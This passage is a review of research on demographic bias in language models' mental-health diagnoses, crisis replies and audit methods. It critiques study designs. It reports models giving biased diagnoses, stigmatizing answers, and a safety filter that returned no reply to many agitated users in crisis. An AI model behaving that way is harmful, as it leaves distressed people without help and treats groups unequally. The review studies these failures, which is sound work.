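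In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. They ran three experiments and repeated each prompt ten times.

In the first experiment, the cases left out the patient's sex and the models had to guess it. GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 36%. All four always guessed that psychiatric patients were female and heart patients were male. These guesses fit familiar stereotypes, but the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case. "Always" may therefore mean that a model made the same guess about one patient ten times.

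In the second experiment, the models could decline to guess. GPT-4o mini always declined, and the others did so in 58% to 84% of cases. The models apparently made many of their guesses in the first experiment only because they had to choose.

The third experiment is the most relevant to dismissal. The researchers stated the patient's sex, asked for the five most likely diagnoses and combined the ten answers into one list for the man and one for the woman. At medium randomness, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

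The difference was smaller than these percentages suggest. If two lists of five share four diagnoses, they contain six different diagnoses between them, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The average overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, so a typical pair of lists differed by about one diagnosis or less.

Some of that difference was probably random. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not compare two lists for patients of the same sex, which would have shown how often the lists differed by chance. When they increased the randomness setting from low to high, the overlap for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.50, although the patients' sexes stayed the same. Even at the low setting, no model's lists for men and women matched completely. Sex may account for some of the remaining difference, but the experiment can't show how much.

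It also doesn't show that women received more psychological diagnoses. Tsintsiper and colleagues counted how many diagnoses differed, not how often the models suggested anxiety or panic. They illustrate their method with a man's list that includes a blood clot in the lung where the woman's includes a panic attack. That would be a serious bias, but they don't report it as a finding.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the patient's sex significantly changed how high the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 8 of 19 cases, but they found no consistent pattern against either sex. Their study has a similar gap, because it did not report whether psychological diagnoses moved up the list for women.

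No published study appears to have counted how often models diagnose anxiety or stress in women and men with the same physical symptoms. Young and Matthews saved a one-sentence reason with each answer and made all 58,080 answers public, but they did not analyze the reasons. Anyone could start such a study by searching the reasons for words such as "anxiety" and comparing how often they appear for women and men, although anxiety has little relevance to cases with broken bones and kidney stones.

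## What happens when the case is ambiguous?

A patient's identity can change a language model's psychiatric diagnosis when the symptoms fit more than one disorder. In clear cases, models tend to give the same diagnosis whoever the patient is. An audit that uses only textbook cases may therefore miss a bias that would affect real patients, whose symptoms are often harder to classify.

The largest reported effect comes from McCalla and colleagues' September 2026 eating disorder study. In ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients and 62% of Black patients. But some of the study's detailed results are hard to reconcile with its design, so the true difference may be much smaller.

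### Clear and ambiguous cases of anorexia

McCalla and colleagues prepared 1,152 vignettes. Half described anorexia that clearly met the DSM's criteria, and half were open to interpretation. Each began by stating the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, command of English and whether he or she lived in a city. Each of the 192 possible combinations of these details appeared with three styles of clinical description, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. Ten models diagnosed every case once, producing 11,520 answers.

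One matched pair concerns a White teenage boy from a low-income background. In the clear version, he has eaten less and less for eight months. He skips most meals, counts every calorie and still fears gaining weight, even though doctors have warned him about his weight loss. In the ambiguous version, his symptoms began about three months after a stressful event. He has lost his appetite and some weight, and his family has noticed that he is withdrawn and shows little emotion. He denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and an assessment of his body image found nothing unusual.

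The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of the clear cases, so an audit limited to those cases would have found no bias. They diagnosed it in only 23.6% of the ambiguous cases, where the groups differed widely:

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Depression | Odds ratio for depression, compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% | 1 |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% | 6.09 |
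| Latine | 7.4% | 71% | 9.57 |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% | 0.50 |

("Latine" is a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina. The depression rate for Asian patients is a calculation from the other published rates.)

Black patients received a depression diagnosis 2.5 times as often as White patients, and their odds of receiving it were six times as high. All ten models gave the diagnosis to Black patients more often, with odds ratios from 2.69 for a small Llama model to 11.72 for Mistral's larger model.

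Random variation can't explain a gap of 37 percentage points. The researchers reran 192 vignettes on eight of the models with the temperature at zero instead of 0.1, and 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Half of those vignettes were clear cases, where the diagnosis almost never changes. Even if every change occurred in an ambiguous case, 95% of the diagnoses in ambiguous cases would have stayed the same.

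### Comparison with clinicians

Some of these differences match the human pattern. In the experiment by Gordon and colleagues, clinicians recognized disturbed eating much less often when the patient was Black, and the models diagnosed anorexia less often in Black patients. The models also diagnosed it less often in low-income patients than in high-income ones (20.1% versus 27.2%), which fits the stereotype that anorexia is an illness of wealthy people.

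Other differences between patient groups don't match human biases. The clinicians in Gordon's study recognized the problem about equally often in Hispanic and White patients, but the models diagnosed anorexia far less often in Latine patients. The models also diagnosed it less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%), contrary to the stereotype that anorexia is a women's illness.

The 17.5% may leave out some cases in which the models recognized an eating disorder in a woman. McCalla and colleagues counted avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people restrict their food without worrying about their weight, as a separate diagnosis, and put atypical anorexia in a category called "other". A model that gave a woman either diagnosis would have recognized an eating disorder, but its answer would not count toward the 17.5%.

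The correct diagnosis is also unclear. McCalla and colleagues say the ambiguous cases were primarily consistent with anorexia, but the boy in the example has little appetite, seems emotionally flat and shows no fear of gaining weight. Depression is at least as plausible. If the other ambiguous cases were similar, the models may have been too quick to diagnose anorexia in Asian patients, and their answers for Black patients may have been reasonable.

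The models' high rate of depression diagnoses in Black patients is even harder to call an inherited bias. McCalla and colleagues suggest the models may have learned it from clinical texts in which Black patients are disproportionately diagnosed with depression. But their introduction cites evidence that clinicians tend to overlook mood symptoms in Black patients.

### Whether every group had the same symptoms

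White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers. White patients overall received the diagnosis 24.8% of the time, so the rate for White men must have been about 50%.

McCalla and colleagues also report odds ratios that compare men of different races. Combined with the overall rates, these give a rough estimate of how often each group received a depression diagnosis:

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Men | Women |
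|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0% |
| Black | 32% | 92% |
| Latine | 94% | 48% |
| Asian | 16% | 14% |

Only the zero is a published count. The other figures are approximate, but they match the published averages for men and women to within about one percentage point.

Black men were less likely than White men to receive a depression diagnosis (odds ratio 0.48). The whole excess among Black patients therefore came from women, for whom the rate was zero if they were White and roughly nine in ten if they were Black. No familiar stereotype would make depression almost certain for Black women and Latino men, impossible for White women and about 50% likely for White men.

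The models might really have responded this way. By the same kind of estimate, about 85% of White women received a diagnosis other than anorexia or depression, perhaps because the words "White" and "woman" in a case about eating led the models to diagnose some other eating disorder.

But a rate of exactly zero for White women is surprising, because the ten models often disagreed with one another. The small Llama model diagnosed depression in 62.2% of all the ambiguous cases, so it must have done so in about 71% of the cases that didn't involve White women. McCalla and colleagues say that the clinical text in each matched pair was identical, character for character. If so, White women appeared with the same withdrawn, flat description as the boy in the example, and none of the models diagnosed them with depression.

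A simpler explanation is that the clinical text differed between groups. The researchers used a script to attach the descriptions to the patients' details, and an error in it could have given White women a description with no signs of depression. The paper's examples of ambiguous wording differ considerably. In one, the patient seems "preoccupied with monitoring intake", while in the matched pair he denies any such preoccupation. This does not prove an error, since the two phrases may come from different styles of description.

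McCalla and colleagues say they posted all 1,152 vignettes on OSF, a public research repository. Comparing the ambiguous descriptions of White women with those of Black women would show whether the wording differed. Without that comparison, the odds ratios of 6.09 and 9.57 are not reliable estimates of racial bias.

If the wording was identical, the 1,152 vignettes would contain only six clinical descriptions, three clear and three ambiguous. The narrow confidence intervals (5.13 to 7.24 for Black patients) don't account for how much the results might change with other descriptions.

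### A single answer from older models

McCalla and colleagues told the models to give only the most likely diagnosis, with no explanation. This made the answers easy to compare, but it also means that a slight preference can result in a different diagnosis.

The low temperature makes this effect stronger. Suppose a model is choosing between depression and anorexia, and gives depression a probability of 55% for one patient and 45% for another. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The model would then diagnose depression 88% of the time for the first patient and 12% for the second, so a ten-point difference would become a 76-point difference. If a clinician asked the same model for a list of likely diagnoses, both disorders would probably appear on both patients' lists.

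Tsintsiper and colleagues found something similar when they asked for five diagnoses. In 24% of cases, Gemini listed the same five for the man and the woman but in a different order. If the top two had changed places, the man and the woman would have received different diagnoses when only one was requested.

The instruction also gave three examples of how to write a diagnosis, including depression and anorexia, which may have led the models to choose those two more often. But every patient's prompt included the same examples, so the examples alone can't explain the differences between groups. Asking for a single answer is also somewhat realistic, since some intake and triage software requires a single category.

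The models were already old when the study came out. They ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 and included neither Gemini nor any version of GPT-5. McCalla and colleagues chose widely used, cheaper models, but they acknowledge leaving out GPT-5 because they had built their software for the previous generation. The two Claude models were no longer available by the time they ran their temperature check.

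More capable models did not differ consistently from less capable ones. Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of ambiguous cases, and the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12.9%. The two Mistral models agreed with each other barely more often than by chance.

### Ratings of patients with anorexia and bulimia

In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) examined how a model rates patients who already have an eating disorder. They took 30 cases from published papers, 22 of anorexia and 8 of bulimia, and wrote four versions of each, in which the patient was a man or a woman living with a male or female partner.

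ChatGPT-4 played the part of a clinical psychologist and filled in two questionnaires about each patient, three times each. One measured eating disorder symptoms and the other quality of life. The researchers also tried MentaLLaMA, a model trained for mental health, but it did not give reliable answers.

The symptom scores were almost the same for men (5.65) and women (5.61), and the partner's sex made no significant difference. This may be because the cases were clear. In 14 of them, the researchers added a statement that the patient had anorexia. The scores were also close to the questionnaire's maximum of 6, which left little room for a difference.

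ChatGPT-4 rated men's mental quality of life as worse, with an average score of 12.8 compared with 15.1 for women. Schnepper and colleagues know of no evidence that men with eating disorders fare worse than women with them. Sexual orientation had no significant effect on the scores, although gay men have a higher risk of eating disorders than heterosexual men.

The cases may have required more guesswork about quality of life than about symptoms. To comply with ChatGPT's content rules, the researchers had removed any mention of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, drug use and sexual abuse. With less information about a patient's state of mind, the model may have relied more on the patient's sex, though the study did not test this.

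The result is also statistically weak. The p-value was 0.04, just under the usual threshold, and the researchers ran six tests, checking for effects of sex, orientation and the combination of the two on both questionnaires. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The researchers also tried to reduce randomness by telling the model in the chat to set its temperature to zero, but that doesn't change the setting.

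### ADHD symptoms and gender

In their October 2026 study of ADHD, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan reversed the usual test by giving GPT-4o a sentence describing a symptom and asking it to choose between "women", "men" and "basketball", an irrelevant option included as a check. In a second version, they replaced "women" and "men" with names such as Kristin and Shawn. The symptoms came from Reddit posts by people who suspected they had ADHD, and included losing track of conversations and leaving belongings scattered everywhere.

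The researchers did not assume that an unbiased model would choose women half the time. They compared its choices with the proportion of women among 2,110 adults with ADHD at Dutch clinics:

| Type of ADHD | Women among Dutch patients | "Women" chosen over "men" | Female name chosen over male name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly inattentive | 59.2% | 80.4% | 38.5% |
| Mainly hyperactive and impulsive | 72.7% | 72.3% | about 60% |
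| Combined | 61.3% | 93.1% | 60.7% |

(The figure of about 60% is an estimate from the published totals.)

For inattentive symptoms, GPT-4o chose women too often when the options were "women" and "men" and too rarely when the options were names. For combined symptoms, it matched the Dutch proportion almost exactly when given names, but chose women far too often when given "women" and "men". Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that explicit labels may trigger an overcorrection learned from training against stereotypes.

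The order of the options may partly explain this. "Women" always came before "men", but the male name always came before the female name. A model that favored the first option would choose women more often in one version and men more often in the other, as GPT-4o did for inattentive symptoms. Order can't be the only influence, though, because GPT-4o still chose the female name for most of the combined symptoms.

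The comparison with the Dutch clinics is also uncertain. Only 44 of their patients had the mainly hyperactive type, and most of their patients overall were women, whereas most studies find more males with ADHD. One older estimate is 1.6 males for every female, which would make 38.5% of people with ADHD female. GPT-4o chose the female name for inattentive symptoms at that same rate, so its result would look biased against women by the Dutch figures but accurate by the older estimate.

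In this experiment, GPT-4o had to connect each sentence with women or men, even though the researchers had removed any information about the writer's sex. This is a different task from diagnosis. The researchers also included no sentences unrelated to ADHD, so GPT-4o might choose "women" just as often for any personal problem.

### When the description decides less

In all three studies, identity seemed to matter more when the symptoms pointed less clearly to an answer. McCalla and colleagues found no differences in clear cases but large ones in ambiguous cases. ChatGPT-4 gave men and women nearly the same symptom scores but different scores for quality of life, which the cases probably left more open. GPT-4o's answers changed most with the wording of the options in a task where the symptoms didn't reveal the person's sex.

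Only McCalla and colleagues compared clear cases with ambiguous ones, and their study is the one with the possible error in its wording. A more careful test comes from outside psychiatry. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as school counselors. The models rated attributes such as a student's potential or likely future career on scales from 1 to 4.

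The researchers wrote 900 descriptions of students. Some gave only vague impressions, while others included grades and attendance. Each description appeared once with the words "a student" and 14 times with a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. Labels changed the ratings by an average of 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 points when it included figures.

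The effect of labels also shrank when the grades were average, so the decline doesn't come only from very good or very bad grades pushing every student to the same end of the scale. Labels for social class changed ratings by 0.31 points when the models had no other information about the student, and by 0.08 points when they were also told that the student had average grades and attendance. For race, the change fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Some of this decline may reflect a drop in random variation, since random variation inflates averages of this kind.

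The direction of the bias varied as well. When models had only the label, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student" and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. But when a description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every labeled group higher than the unlabeled student. Black boys, for example, scored 0.56 points higher when the models judged whether students belonged in a gifted program. Identity therefore seems to influence ratings more when clear information is lacking, but not always against disadvantaged groups.

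School ratings differ from diagnoses, and a psychiatrist rarely has evidence as definite as a grade average. Even a detailed case may therefore leave a model with much to interpret.

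## Do chatbots answer distressed people differently depending on who they seem to be?

Chatbots' replies to distressed people can vary with a user's apparent race, but nobody has shown convincingly that race causes the difference. The evidence is much weaker than that from vignettes. The best-known study compared replies to people who had written about different problems, and it mainly tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer experiments match their prompts more carefully, but they mostly concern physical symptoms and often allow only yes-or-no answers.

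Conversations are harder to test than written cases. Users rarely ask for a diagnosis or state their race, so researchers mostly have to rely on indirect cues. The chatbot's reply is ordinary prose, so they also have to decide what makes one reply worse than another.

### Replies to posts on Reddit

For *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) collected 12,513 posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4 reply to some of them. Most Reddit users are anonymous, so the researchers also had GPT-4 guess each poster's race, age and sex. Some posters had stated their race, but for others GPT-4 relied on clues such as a mention of knotless braids, a hairstyle associated with Black culture. One of the researchers checked 100 posts and agreed with GPT-4 about the poster's race in 94.

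Software then scored each reply from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong) on three kinds of empathy: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's experience, and asking about it further.

The researchers compared replies to 253 authors whom GPT-4 had labeled Black, 58 labeled Asian, 47 labeled White and 520 whose race it could not guess. Replies to Black authors scored 2% to 13% lower than replies to authors of unknown race, according to the paper's abstract, or 2% to 15% lower, according to its introduction. Scores did not differ significantly by sex or age.

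This comparison shows a disparity, but not necessarily a bias, because the authors had written different posts. The forums included r/BlackMentalHealth and r/blackladies, and GPT-4 could guess an author's race only if the post contained some sign of it. For instance, someone describing racism at work might get practical advice, while someone describing a breakup might get sympathy. Reddit users' replies had a similar gap, averaging 0.45 for Black authors and 0.50 for White authors. GPT-4 and the Reddit users may have shared a bias, or the posts may have needed different replies.

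Gabriel and colleagues also ran a matched test. They took 11 posts that contained no clues to the writer's identity and wrote eight versions of each, in which the writer seemed to be a Black or White man or woman. Some versions stated this outright, and others hinted at it with phrases such as "wearing my natural hair". GPT-4 and workers on Mechanical Turk replied to every version. The table shows simple averages of the published empathy scores.

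| Who replied | Author seemed Black | Author seemed White | Original post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

When the posts were otherwise identical, GPT-4's racial gap almost disappeared. The workers' gap was larger, at about 11%. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a modest bias in GPT-4, but comparing otherwise identical posts is still the better test. The result gives little support to the paper's conclusion that leading models "behave inequitably in mental healthcare". GPT-4 also expressed more warmth than the workers did toward every group.

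When the researchers told GPT-4 not to use the race, sex or age of the people who wrote the real posts, its replies to Black posters still scored significantly lower than its replies to posters of unknown race. When they told it to take those details into account, they found no significant racial differences. The same instruction did not work for the older GPT-3.5. Even for GPT-4, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the gap had gone, because the comparison included only 47 White posters.

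No one appears to have repeated the study with a current model. The closest recent research tests only whether a chatbot tells some users to see a doctor more readily than others.

### Advice to see a doctor

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They wrote 4,440 health questions, such as whether someone with two days of unexplained weight loss should go to the doctor, and required yes-or-no answers. They based the questions on a set that Kearney and colleagues compiled for *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025).

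The researchers signaled the user's race in four ways. They added a note with the user's name to the model's memory, added a note stating the user's race, inserted an earlier chat by a real Black or White user, or rewrote the question in African American English.

Depending on which cue indicated the user's race, GPT-5.2 advised Black users to see a doctor between 0.993 and 1.077 times as often as White users. If it gave that advice to 80% of White users, it would give it to between 79% and 86% of Black users. Some cues differed significantly from others in which group the model favored, so an audit that used only one cue could have reported a bias in either direction. The differences between women and men were smaller, with ratios from 0.985 to 1.001.

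The type of cue mattered more than the race it suggested. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2 answered yes 72% of the time under one condition and 92% under another. Random variation can't explain the gap, because rerunning the same prompts typically moved these averages by about one percentage point or less.

The models also missed many of the cues. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified nearly all users whose race was stated in the prompt. It identified only 9% to 36% of those with names common among Black Americans, depending on the list, and 10% of those who wrote in African American English. With earlier chats, the figure was below 1%. An audit that relies on names may therefore find no bias partly because the model seldom connects the names with a race. However, a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal every association that affects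 its advice.

A higher rate of "yes" doesn't always mean better care, since some minor symptoms don't need a doctor. The examples are physical symptoms such as tremors and bruising, so the results may not apply to someone who reports panic attacks or hearing voices.

Some other studies have looked at more than yes-or-no answers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) asked models and clinicians whether patients could look after themselves at home, should visit a clinic or needed further resources. Changing the patient's gender or style of writing altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians', even though the clinical facts stayed the same. Like a flip rate, this result doesn't show whether one group consistently fared worse.

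*Dr. Bias* (2025) measured how easy models' medical advice was to read. American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the least readable advice in every medical category, closely followed by Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. These groups and Black patients also got the longest answers. A long, hard-to-read answer could be a serious problem for someone in distress, and an audit that checked only what the models recommended would miss it.

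### Dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, and many Black Americans use it at least some of the time. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that whether a text used this dialect affected models' judgments of its writer. This is a reason to test dialect in mental health conversations, but the finding may not carry over, because judging whether someone is a criminal is a very different task from replying to someone who can't sleep.

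The health questions in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment are a closer test. Dialect changed the models' answers differently from the other cues, and race may not be the reason. One of the open models, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models. It may have been responding to informal grammar, in which case a White user who wrote informally might get similar answers. Black users who write in the dialect would be affected either way.

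How well the text imitates the dialect also matters. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their questions, turning "I have been bruising easily" into "I been bruizin' easy". A native speaker of the dialect reviewed all 546 translated phrases and corrected two. A converted passage about identity theft in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) looks less natural, spelling "their" as "dair" and "details" as "deatals". A model that responds badly to such text may be reacting to what look like typing errors rather than to the way people actually write.

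Dialect tests may also cover only a small share of what Black users write to chatbots about their mental health. Gabriel and colleagues ran their Reddit posts through an older program that guesses race from dialect. It classified only 7 of 499 posts from r/BlackMentalHealth as African American English, and none of 145 from r/blackladies. The program may have missed some, but most people on these forums probably write in something close to standard English.

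Models can also treat dialect speakers differently without giving them worse advice. For *Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write conversations between a health educator and an African American patient with heart failure. They told it to have the patient speak African American English and the educator speak standard English, but in some conversations the educator used the dialect too. The researchers warn that patients may find this disrespectful.

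A friendly tone can also hide stereotyping. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect drew on stereotypes about Black people's upbringing but expressed them more positively than human writers did. A reply containing such stereotypes might score highly on an empathy measure like the one in the Reddit study.

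### Stigma toward a diagnosis

A chatbot could treat Black users worse without detecting their race, if it responds badly to a diagnosis that Black people receive more often. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and four Llama models for stigma toward people with schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or depression. The models read short descriptions of people with these conditions and answered questions from a US public opinion survey, such as whether they would work closely with the person or expected the person to be violent.

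GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Four of the five models showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. The largest Llama model almost always answered that the person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. None of the models showed stigma toward a comparison person with only everyday worries. The researchers had also given the models instructions based on guidelines for good therapy, and these instructions reduced stigma or left it unchanged in most models.

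These questions are an indirect measure. The question about marrying into one's family doesn't literally apply to a chatbot, and a chatbot's survey answers may not predict how it treats a user who mentions having schizophrenia. But if stigma did affect its replies, it would affect Black and White users unequally.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dismissive reply to 60% of users who mention a schizophrenia diagnosis and 30% of users who mention a mood disorder, whatever their race. In Eack and colleagues' study of psychiatric inpatients, 45% of Black patients and 19% of White patients received a diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. If all these patients mentioned their diagnosis to the chatbot, about 44% of the Black patients and 36% of the White patients would get a dismissive reply. As with the emergency cases that mentioned homelessness, an audit that changed only the user's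 race would miss this difference.

Some of the Black patients in this example might actually have bipolar disorder. If so, a clinician's error would have exposed them to the stigma of an illness they don't have.

Moore and colleagues also found that models handled some symptoms of psychosis badly. GPT-4o responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When a user wondered why everyone was acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead", none of the models replied that the user was alive. Human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the full set of messages, which also covered suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

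The people described in the stigma experiment varied in race and gender, but the main results are broken down only by condition. Those results can't show whether the models expected more violence from a Black man with schizophrenia than from a White man with the same symptoms. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could check.

### Users in crisis

Recent tests suggest that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to direct users to help (Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, TIME, October 2026).

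*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 25 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also edited a model's draft to produce a list of things a good reply should do. In conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, 35.3% of final replies left out at least one recommended step, such as naming a suitable crisis service.

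The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete responses and found that 94.5% of the conversations still included some encouragement to contact a crisis line, a professional or another person.

The models scored almost the same for users under 18 (70.7%) as for adults (71.0%). Rein and colleagues also compared types of crisis and how far the user had gone toward self-harm, but they did not label the conversations by race or sex. Even with those labels, they could not have isolated bias, because the clinicians wrote a separate conversation for each case. A comparison of Black and White users would have had the same problem as the Reddit study.

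One model's safety filter returned no answer in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. If the filter misclassified some groups' ordinary language as agitation, it would leave those users without a reply more often, but nobody appears to have tested this.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* varied patients' race and sex in a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, it showed crisis messages unpredictably, and more often when the patient had not described a method than when the patient had. Race and sex had no significant effect, but 960 responses were too few to rule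 out differences large enough to matter to patients.

Research is lacking on whether models attribute women's physical symptoms to stress, including in conversations. A single question and answer might not reveal such a bias, because a chatbot could ask sensible questions about chest pain at first and suggest stress only several messages later, after the user mentions trouble at work.

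## What should a model's answers be compared with?

The best standard for judging a model's psychiatric diagnoses is probably a diagnosis by experts who don't know the patient's race or sex. No published audit of a language model appears to have used this standard. Most audits only compare the model's answers with each other, which can show that a patient's identity changed the answer but not which answer was wrong.

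Whether a model counts as biased can depend on what its answers are compared with. Suppose a model diagnoses schizophrenia in 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients with identical symptoms. The model is biased if the two rates should be equal. It is less biased than clinicians who diagnose it in 40% and 20% of the same patients. Some people would argue that the ten-point gap is correct if schizophrenia really is more common among Black Americans.

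### The same patient with a different identity

A counterfactual pair compares the model's answers to two cases that differ only in the patient's identity. This is easy to do and isolates the effect of identity, but the answer used as the reference, such as the one for a White man, may itself be wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, for example, a small Llama model treated patients of every identity almost identically, but it almost always recommended the high opioid dose. It fully agreed with the answers supplied with the Q-Pain cases only 5% of the time, while a DeepSeek model agreed with them 85% of the time. Those answers are a limited standard too. The supplied answer is a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the cases can't be used to test whether a model would give opioids to people who shouldn't have them. Young and Matthews also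 warn against treating the answers as a standard of care.

Comparing a model's answers across patient identities also misses errors that it makes equally often for every group. If a model mistakes bipolar disorder for schizophrenia in half of Black patients and half of White patients, the comparison will show no gap.

### Clinicians who judge the same cases

Researchers can find out whether a model is more biased than clinicians by giving both the same vignettes, with the same changes to the patient's identity. Few studies have done this. MedPerturb did, and the models' answers changed more than the clinicians' did. Deb and Rodman compared two models' pain ratings with those of the trainees in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested psychiatric diagnosis.

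Other studies have only part of this comparison. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* compares participants' judgments of how urgently the patients in 45 vignettes needed care with expected answers. The researchers then added "White" or "Black" to the vignettes, but only to test GPT-4, so the results include no measure of human racial bias to compare with the model's. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models Across Versions, Prompting Techniques* (Fong, Carollo and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on 46 psychiatric cases but does not vary the patients' identity.

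Fong and colleagues point out that "accuracy" in such a test means agreement with the diagnosis supplied with the case. They cite a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which clinicians agreed only moderately with one another, and least about schizoaffective disorder and PTSD. Bias is a particular concern for both of these diagnoses. Auditors can compare a model with the average tendency of many clinicians, but they can't assume that any one clinician is right.

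An auditor could also reuse an old experiment. For example, the auditor could give a model the account of a young woman's disturbed eating that Gordon and colleagues gave to clinicians, and compare the model's answers with theirs. However, clinicians' judgments may have changed since 2006, and the experiment may be in the model's training data.

### Hospital records and blinded experts

Hospital records contain a diagnosis for almost every patient, which makes them a convenient standard. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) used this standard to test GPT-4o. The researchers switched the patient's gender in 50 notes about heart patients and compared the model's suggested diagnoses with the hospital's diagnosis at discharge. If the hospital had misdiagnosed a woman, a correct diagnosis from GPT-4o would have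 lowered its score.

Biased records make this problem worse. In the invented clinic of 200 patients, clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia in 30 people in group A, but blinded experts found it in only 20 of them. If the experts were right, ten of the clinic's diagnoses were mistaken. A model that copied the clinic would still match all 200 records and score 100%, while a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would match only 190 and score 95%.

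Other medical software has already had a similar problem. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes algorithms that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients' care cost less because they had less access to it, so the algorithms systematically underestimated how urgently they needed care.

Blinded experts can't respond to a patient's race if the blinding works. An auditor could take records like those from the Cincinnati study, restore the patients' race and give the records to a model. The auditor would then count how often the model diagnosed schizophrenia in people the experts had diagnosed with a mood disorder, and how often it missed schizophrenia in people the experts had diagnosed with it. This would test directly for the error clinicians seem to make with Black men.

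Blinding has limits, though. The experts can use only what the interviewer asked about and recorded, and the interviewer knew the patient's race. Editors may also remove something relevant, such as an experience of racism that would make a patient's suspicions reasonable. Blinding is also expensive because experts must review every case, which may be why even the larger of the two blinded studies described here included only 610 patients.

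### Rates in the population

Surveys that use structured interviews estimate how common a disorder is in each group, including among people who never see a psychiatrist. An auditor can compare a model's overall rates of diagnosis with these estimates, but a model could match them exactly and still diagnose the wrong people. The interviewers may also have been biased.

The survey also has to cover the right population. Interviewers diagnosed schizophrenia or a related disorder in 4.1% of Black adults in Anglin and colleagues' household survey, but in 45% of Black inpatients in Eack and colleagues' study. The right figure for people who ask a chatbot about hearing voices is presumably in between, but nobody has measured it.

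Population figures are easiest to use when a model invents the patients. In another part of the heart study, GPT-4 wrote cases of 15 heart conditions and overrepresented men in 14 of them, compared with national data. Liu and colleagues had three Chinese models write 8,289 teaching cases and found that the patients did not match China's population. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, compared five models' invented cases with US disease rates for each race, and the models' rankings of possible diagnoses with lists from experts.

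*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, April 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind in mental health. Keough described people with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income level and relationship status to four inexpensive models. For each person, the models filled in standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and alcohol use. Keough told them to base the answers on how likely the symptoms were in that group. Each description had two versions, one written like a clinician's intake form and the other in the first person. Keough ran each version 30 times on every model, for a total of 28,800 responses.

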